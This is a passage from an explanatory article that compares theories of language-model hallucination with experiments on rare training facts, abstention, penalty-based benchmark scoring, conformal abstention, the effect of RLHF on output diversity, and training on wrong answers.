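The theorems therefore support a narrower conclusion than Karbasi and colleagues draw. Valid text alone is not enough for exact breadth or for detection on most collections of interest, but complete, correct labels are enough. The proofs don't establish whether ordinary ratings are enough.

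Feedback may also reduce errors by teaching a model when to abstain. In the earlier example, a model had never seen the birthdays of 200 people and guessed them. If raters check its guesses for 20 of these people, they will probably find all of them wrong. A model that can tell familiar people from unfamiliar ones could then learn to abstain on the other 180 as well. It would gain validity by answering fewer questions, but it would cover no more of K because the labels would not reveal any correct birthdays.

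Practice matches theory most closely where a program can check the output. A compiler correctly reports whether code compiles, and it can do this with little compute for as many outputs as the developer wants, including those from each new version of the model. No similar program exists for checking birthdays that nobody has recorded.

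## How trained language models compare with the theory

No experiment can show directly whether a trained model satisfies a theorem about generation in the limit, because every training run ends and nobody has a full list of the valid strings of a real language. But the theory suggests patterns to look for. A model should make more mistakes about facts that its training text rarely mentions, and fewer if it may decline to answer. Avoiding mistakes should somewhat narrow the range of valid text it produces, and training on wrong answers labeled as wrong should help it avoid mistakes. The evidence is strongest for the predictions about rare facts and declining to answer.

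### Facts that appear once in the training data

The earlier lower bound ties a calibrated model's hallucination rate to the share of training examples whose fact appears only once. Miao and Kearns (2025) tested this link in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* by building training sets in which they controlled that share.

The first experiments used bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it. Each fact was a row of six items from the film database IMDb: an actor, a co-star, a film, its director, its genre and its year. The researchers copied some facts more often than others, trained each model on 10,000 randomly drawn rows and had it generate 10,000 more. As the share of facts that appeared only once in training rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%.

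At the top of that range, a calibrated model should hallucinate nearly all the time. The bigram models could hallucinate less often because their miscalibration also grew with the share of facts seen once. Unlike the models in the birthday examples, they can also make errors by joining parts of two true rows into a false one. After writing "drama", for example, a bigram model picks a year from all the dramas in its data. Some of the trend may therefore come from the weakness of the bigram model.

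Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned four small neural networks (T5-Small, T5-Large, GPT2-Medium and GPT2-Large) on invented biographies. Each biography gave a name, birth date, home town, college, major, job title and employer. All the training sets were the same size, but the share of biographies that appeared only once ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%. The models learned faster and hallucinated less when fewer biographies appeared only once. These networks can use the whole preceding text, so the link between rare facts and hallucination isn't limited to bigram models.

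### Deliberate miscalibration

According to the bound, a model must be miscalibrated to hallucinate at a rate much lower than the share of facts seen exactly once in training. Miao and Kearns made their models miscalibrated by repeating a few randomly chosen training examples. In some bigram runs with 5,000 training rows, counting 312 of the rows an extra time halved the hallucination rate. Counting every row an extra time had no effect because it left all the proportions the same.

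Another experiment tested the same idea on T5-Small with a training set in which 27.65% of the biographies appeared once. For the last third of training, 5% of the examples were repeated ten times. The hallucination rate fell by about 40%, while the model's accuracy when asked for a particular fact stayed about the same. Without the repetition, accuracy kept improving slowly, but the hallucination rate remained high.

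The results for the GPT-2 models were different:

| Models | Effect of repetition early in training | Effect of repetition late in training |
|---|---|---|
| T5-Small and T5-Large | little change in hallucination | less hallucination |
| GPT2-Medium and GPT2-Large | 8–10% less hallucination | more hallucination |

Repeating examples at both stages helped none of the four models. Miao and Kearns suspect that the two families differ because T5 reads its input in both directions and GPT-2 reads only from left to right. With only two families to compare, it's hard to rule out other explanations.

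The increase in the GPT-2 models is compatible with the bound, because miscalibration can also raise the error rate. Miao and Kearns think repetition helps when it moves probability from uncertain statements to well-learned ones. They also warn that a model may then produce the repeated facts too often, making its output less varied.

### New truths and new falsehoods

Under Kalai and Vempala's assumptions about unseen statements, a model has almost no chance of producing a new true statement. In science, however, known regularities make some unseen statements much more plausible than others. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to a "frontier" of unseen statements, each with a probability between α and β of being true.

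When a model outputs frontier statements, the expected ratio of discoveries to hallucinations is between α/(1 − α) and β/(1 − β). For example, if α is 20% and β is 50%, the expected ratio is between one discovery for every four hallucinations and one for every hallucination. The model can avoid these hallucinations only by not outputting frontier statements, but then it can't make these discoveries.

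Uzunoglu and colleagues tested the role of rare examples in two open-weight models, gpt-oss-20b and gemma-3-12b-it. In one task, the model received a set of chemical elements, some target properties and a partial description of a crystal structure, and had to name the material. The training data came from the November 2024 version of a database, and the test materials first appeared in the September 2025 version. The other task was to find a single edit to a DNA sequence that would produce a given pattern of gene regulation.

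Both models made more discoveries in both tasks as the share of one-off examples rose from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. A more varied training set might explain this, so in a further test on gpt-oss-20b, every training set had 10,000 examples from the same 5,000 combinations of elements. Discoveries still increased with the share of combinations that appeared once.

Uzunoglu and colleagues had gpt-oss-20b make 16 attempts at each of a set of unseen materials from the 2024 database. Models trained with more one-off examples produced more correct new materials and more hallucinations. This result is the closest experimental parallel to the conflict between breadth and validity, though it doesn't rule out a better training method that increases breadth without reducing validity.

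The experiment also defines a rare fact more loosely than the theorem does. It treats a material as one-off if no other training example has the same combination of elements, whereas the theorem counts repetitions of the same statement. The experiment counts an answer as a discovery only if it exactly matches the recorded one, so it may miss other materials that meet the requirements.

When Uzunoglu and colleagues trained gpt-oss-20b for three or five passes over the second-stage data instead of one, its calibration error rose with the share of one-off examples, but the number of discoveries no longer rose with that share. The extra passes increased discoveries when there were few one-off examples, but a single pass produced the most when there were many. Repetition, which Miao and Kearns used to reduce hallucination, can therefore also reduce the number of new truths a model produces.

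### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Declining to answer is the practical form of one-sided error. The model gives up some right answers to avoid giving wrong ones. Most tests of language models discourage this, because they give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess at a birthday has an expected score of 1/365, which is better than the zero for declining.

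In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular evaluations and found only one that gives any credit for admitting uncertainty. Even that one, WildBench, may score "I don't know" lower (3 or 4 out of 10) than a fair answer with factual errors (5 or 6). Developers use such scores to choose between models and training methods, so a method that makes a model more honest about its uncertainty can appear to make the model worse.

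Kalai and colleagues propose penalizing wrong answers and stating the penalty in the question. Suppose a right answer scores 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L. An answer with probability p of being right then has an expected score of p − (1 − p)L, which is above zero exactly when p is above L/(1 + L). Setting L = t/(1 − t) therefore makes answering better than abstaining only when p is above a chosen threshold t.

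For a threshold of 75%, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. At 80% confidence, the expected score from answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so the model should answer. At 60% confidence, it is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so the model should abstain. The penalty is 9 points at a threshold of 90% and 99 points at 99%. As the threshold approaches 100%, the penalty grows without limit and the model should answer only when it is certain, as in the theory of one-sided error.

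The scoring rule can change which of two models ranks higher. Kalai and colleagues gave two OpenAI models, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, the 4,326 factual questions in the SimpleQA test. o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly, GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and both abstained on the rest. By accuracy alone, o4-mini ranks higher. If each correct answer earns a point and each error loses one, o4-mini scores −56 points per hundred questions and GPT-5-mini scores −5.

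When both models were told to guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini stopped abstaining almost entirely. Its correct answers rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%, and its errors rose from 20.8% to 76.7%. Only about 9% of the extra answers were right, compared with 43% of the answers it gave when it was free to abstain. GPT-5-mini had therefore been abstaining mostly on questions it would have got wrong, and abstaining had lowered its share of correct answers by only about six percentage points.

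In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues also tested a simple way to make a model abstain more, using four of the best models at the time. The model answers each question twice, checks whether the answers agree, and abstains if they don't. The figures below are calculated from their published scores and may be off by a percentage point.

| Model | Right, before → after | Wrong, before → after | No answer, before → after |
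|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 1% → 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 7% → 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 4% → 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 33% → 46% |

The check reduced both errors and accuracy in all four models, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With a penalty of 1 point, all four scored higher with the check.

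Telling the models about the penalty made them abstain more, but not enough. Without the check, all four scored below zero with penalties of 3 and 9 points, so they would have scored higher by never answering. The models were overconfident, a form of miscalibration that doesn't reduce hallucination.

These experiments show that common scoring rules favour guessing, but not how much of the guessing in today's models comes from those rules. Measuring that would require training otherwise identical models under different rules.

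### Error and abstention rates in late 2026

*AA-Omniscience*, a test of factual knowledge introduced by Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) of the testing company Artificial Analysis, already penalizes wrong answers. Its main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 50%. Scores range from −100 to 100, and abstaining does not change the score.

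The current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, dates from October 2026. Gemini 4 Carbon leads it with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%. The published figures allow a rough estimate of how Carbon and Fable 5.1 reached their scores, and how the same answers would score under other penalties.

| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
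|---|---|---|
| Right | 59% | 68% |
| Wrong | 5% | 22% |
| Partly right or no answer | 37% | 10% |
| Score with no penalty | 59 | 68 |
| Score with a penalty of 1 (50% threshold) | 54 | 46 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 (75% threshold) | 45 | 2 |
| Score with a penalty of 9 (90% threshold) | 18 | −130 |

Carbon comes closer to one-sided error than Fable 5.1. It leaves out much more, but is wrong less than a quarter as often. Fable 5.1 is the better choice only for users who would accept an answer with less than about a 35% chance of being right. The comparison is a little unfair to Fable 5.1 at high penalties, because neither model was given information about those penalties, and both might have abstained more with it.

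Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't get right. The error rates in the theory have a different denominator. The hallucination rate is 11% for Carbon and about 69% for Fable 5.1, even though Fable 5.1 gives a wrong answer to only 22% of all questions. The lowest rate on the current version is 4%, for Gemini 4 Argon.

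A low rate of this kind doesn't require much knowledge, since a model that abstained on every question would have a rate of zero. On the previous version of the test, Artificial Analysis recorded the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

Scores have risen quickly since the benchmark's first version appeared in November 2025. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, only four of 40 models scored above zero then, with Gemini 3 Pro first at 13 and Claude 4.1 Opus second at 4.8. Before the October 2026 revision, GPT-6 Astra led that version with 44. The revision removed questions that had become too easy, so most models score lower on the new version.

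### What conformal abstention guarantees

A penalty encourages a model to abstain but doesn't limit how often it will be wrong. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, can limit the error rate by using a sample of checked answers to set a threshold for abstaining. In 2024 Yasin Abbasi Yadkori and colleagues applied it to language models. Their model answers a question several times, rates how similar the answers are, and abstains if the similarity is below the threshold.

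Suppose a developer wants the model to give wrong answers to at most 5% of questions, and has 999 questions with known answers. The developer finds the least strict threshold at which the model gives at most 49 wrong answers to these questions. If the next question comes from the same population, the model has at most a 5% chance of answering it wrongly.

This follows from grouping the new question with the other 999. At the chosen threshold, the model gives at most 50 wrong answers to these 1,000 questions. Before anyone looks at the answers, each question is equally likely to be the new one, so the chance that the model answers the new question wrongly is at most 50/1,000. The argument doesn't depend on how the model works or whether its confidence is calibrated. If its confidence poorly predicts whether its answers are correct, the threshold will be strict and the model will abstain often.

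The guarantee is weaker than it may sound in several ways:

- **It counts all questions, including those the model declines.** A model that answers 100 questions out of 1,000 and gets 50 of them wrong meets the 5% target, although half its answers are wrong.
- **It is an average over topics.** If birthdays make up 2% of the questions, the model could get all of them wrong and still meet the target.
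- **It depends on the source of the questions.** A threshold set on trivia questions implies nothing about medical ones.
- **It can't reach zero.** With 999 checked questions, the developer can't guarantee an error rate below 1 in 1,000 unless the model always abstains.

The method therefore bounds the error rate under a known distribution, which is closer to PAC learning than to one-sided error. It also needs someone to identify the wrong answers, so it can't learn from valid text alone.

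### Variety before and after post-training

The breadth theorem might suggest that a model's output will become less varied if developers reduce its errors in post-training, and this often happens. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023), Robert Kirk and colleagues compared models fine-tuned on human-written examples with models that had also gone through RLHF. The RLHF models performed better on unfamiliar inputs, but their answers to the same prompt were much less varied.

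A model's output can become both better and less varied without the loss of variety being necessary for the improvement. A common form of RLHF maximises the average rating of the model's outputs, minus a constant β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model. The ideal solution multiplies the original probability of each output by e^(rating/β), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

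Suppose two endings to a story are valid and equally probable in the original model, but raters give one a score of 1 and the other 0.5. If β is 0.1, the first ending becomes e⁵, or about 148, times as probable as the second. The raters' mild preference has nearly eliminated one of the valid endings without removing any invalid output.

*Verbalized Sampling* (2025), by Jiayi Zhang and colleagues, provides evidence that rater preferences have this effect. They found that raters tend to prefer familiar, typical text, even when the alternatives are about equally good. They also found that users can recover much of the lost variety by asking for several responses with a probability for each, such as five jokes instead of one. In creative writing, this increased diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1, and it didn't reduce factual accuracy in their tests. The trained models could therefore still produce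 much of the variety, and they hadn't needed to lose it to avoid errors.

In mathematics, where a program can check the final answer, models that make fewer errors per attempt do produce less varied solutions. Yang Yue and colleagues reported in 2025 that models trained by reinforcement learning solved more problems than their base models on the first attempt. When each model had a few hundred attempts per problem, the base models solved more. In those experiments, training made correct solutions more frequent but made some of the rarer ones harder to find.

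These studies all measure how evenly a model spreads its probability, whereas the theorem defines breadth by which strings the model can output at all. A fall in the diversity they measure is therefore weak evidence for the theorem, even where errors also fall.

Abstention gives a more direct measure of how many correct answers a model loses by avoiding errors. When GPT-5-mini was free to abstain on SimpleQA, it avoided errors on 56% of the questions and lost correct answers on about 6%. The loss was modest because the model could often identify its unreliable answers. If it had abstained at random, it would have lost correct answers on about 14% of the questions.

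### Training on wrong answers

Alansari and Luqman list a shortage of negative examples among the causes of hallucination in pretraining. Some post-training methods do use negative examples. For instance, reinforcement learning with an automatic checker makes correct outputs more probable and incorrect ones less probable, and researchers can separate the two effects.

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025), Xinyu Zhu and colleagues trained language models on mathematics problems, only rewarding correct attempts in some runs and only penalizing incorrect ones in others. Rewarding correct attempts improved the first answer but reduced the number of problems the model could solve in many tries. Penalizing incorrect attempts improved results for both single and repeated tries, and often matched standard methods that use both rewards and penalties.

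Suppose a model solves a problem by one correct method 36% of the time and by another 24% of the time, and gives a wrong answer the other 40%. If training removes the wrong answer and rescales the rest, the two methods get 60% and 40%, which keeps their original proportion. By contrast, training that rewards correct attempts reinforces the first method more often because the model uses it more often, so the first method can crowd out the second.

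This fits the theoretical result that negative examples can remove the conflict between breadth and validity, but only in a favourable case, where the model already had correct solutions that could gain the probability taken from incorrect ones. If a model has never seen someone's birthday, suppressing one wrong date mostly makes the other 363 wrong dates more likely.

Guo and Li trained small transformers to tell a random set of "facts" from all other strings of 15 letters. One model had 15,145 parameters, the same as the number of facts. Although the training data included labelled non-facts, the model gave some of them the same high confidence as the facts, as Guo and Li's theory of limited memory predicts.

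Guo and Li then gave the facts more weight in training relative to the non-facts. The model assigned higher confidence to the facts, but it also assigned high confidence to a much larger share of the non-facts, so hallucination rose sharply. They therefore recommend putting more emphasis on rejecting non-facts. The experiment shows that negative examples can help even when the facts follow no pattern, although the networks are tiny and nobody can list the non-facts about the real world in the same way.

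Negative examples can also train a separate program to detect hallucinations, and the choice of errors in those examples matters a great deal. In *SHAM-Bench*, Huang and Lane (2026) tested seven detection methods on 6,461 outputs in which people had marked the hallucinated words. They scored each method from 0 to 1, and a method had to find most of the hallucinated words and flag few others to score high.

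A detector trained on RAGTruth, a labelled collection, scored 0.87 on that collection's questions about a given text, but 0.35 on biographies from outside it. LettuceDetect, another detector trained on RAGTruth, scored 0.83 on the questions and 0.20 on the biographies. GPT-5-mini, which was given instructions but no special training for the task, scored 0.60 and 0.53. Training on one kind of error therefore helped little with another, as one would expect if invalid text has no standard distribution.

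### Worst cases, endless time and looking things up

The impossibility theorems concern the worst case, but no one arranges web pages to make a learner fail, and the actual world may be much easier to learn than the worst candidate. A model can therefore do well in practice without contradicting these theorems. If it does badly, the cause may be more ordinary, such as too little training.

The theorems are hard to confirm or refute by experiment because they assume unlimited time, and no finite record of errors can show whether a generator has made its last one. The calibration bound is easier to test because it applies to a finite training set and to measurable quantities, so most of the experiments concern it.

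The theory also describes a model that answers from what it learned in training, while many current systems can search the web, read documents and run programs. A model that looks up a birthday has evidence that its training text may have lacked, so the share of birthdays that appeared only once in training no longer sets a minimum error rate for the whole system. A model that runs its code before presenting it can find and fix errors.

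A model that looks things up can still hallucinate, because it may misreport what it finds. In the outputs that Huang and Lane collected, people marked about 4% of the words as hallucinated in answers based on a supplied text, compared with 23% in biographies that models wrote from memory. Different models wrote the two sets of outputs and different annotators marked them, so the supplied text may explain only part of the gap. Kalai and colleagues point out that accuracy will never reach 100%, however well a model can search or reason, because some questions have no answer to find. If no accessible record gives someone's birthday, for example, the model still has to abstain or guess.
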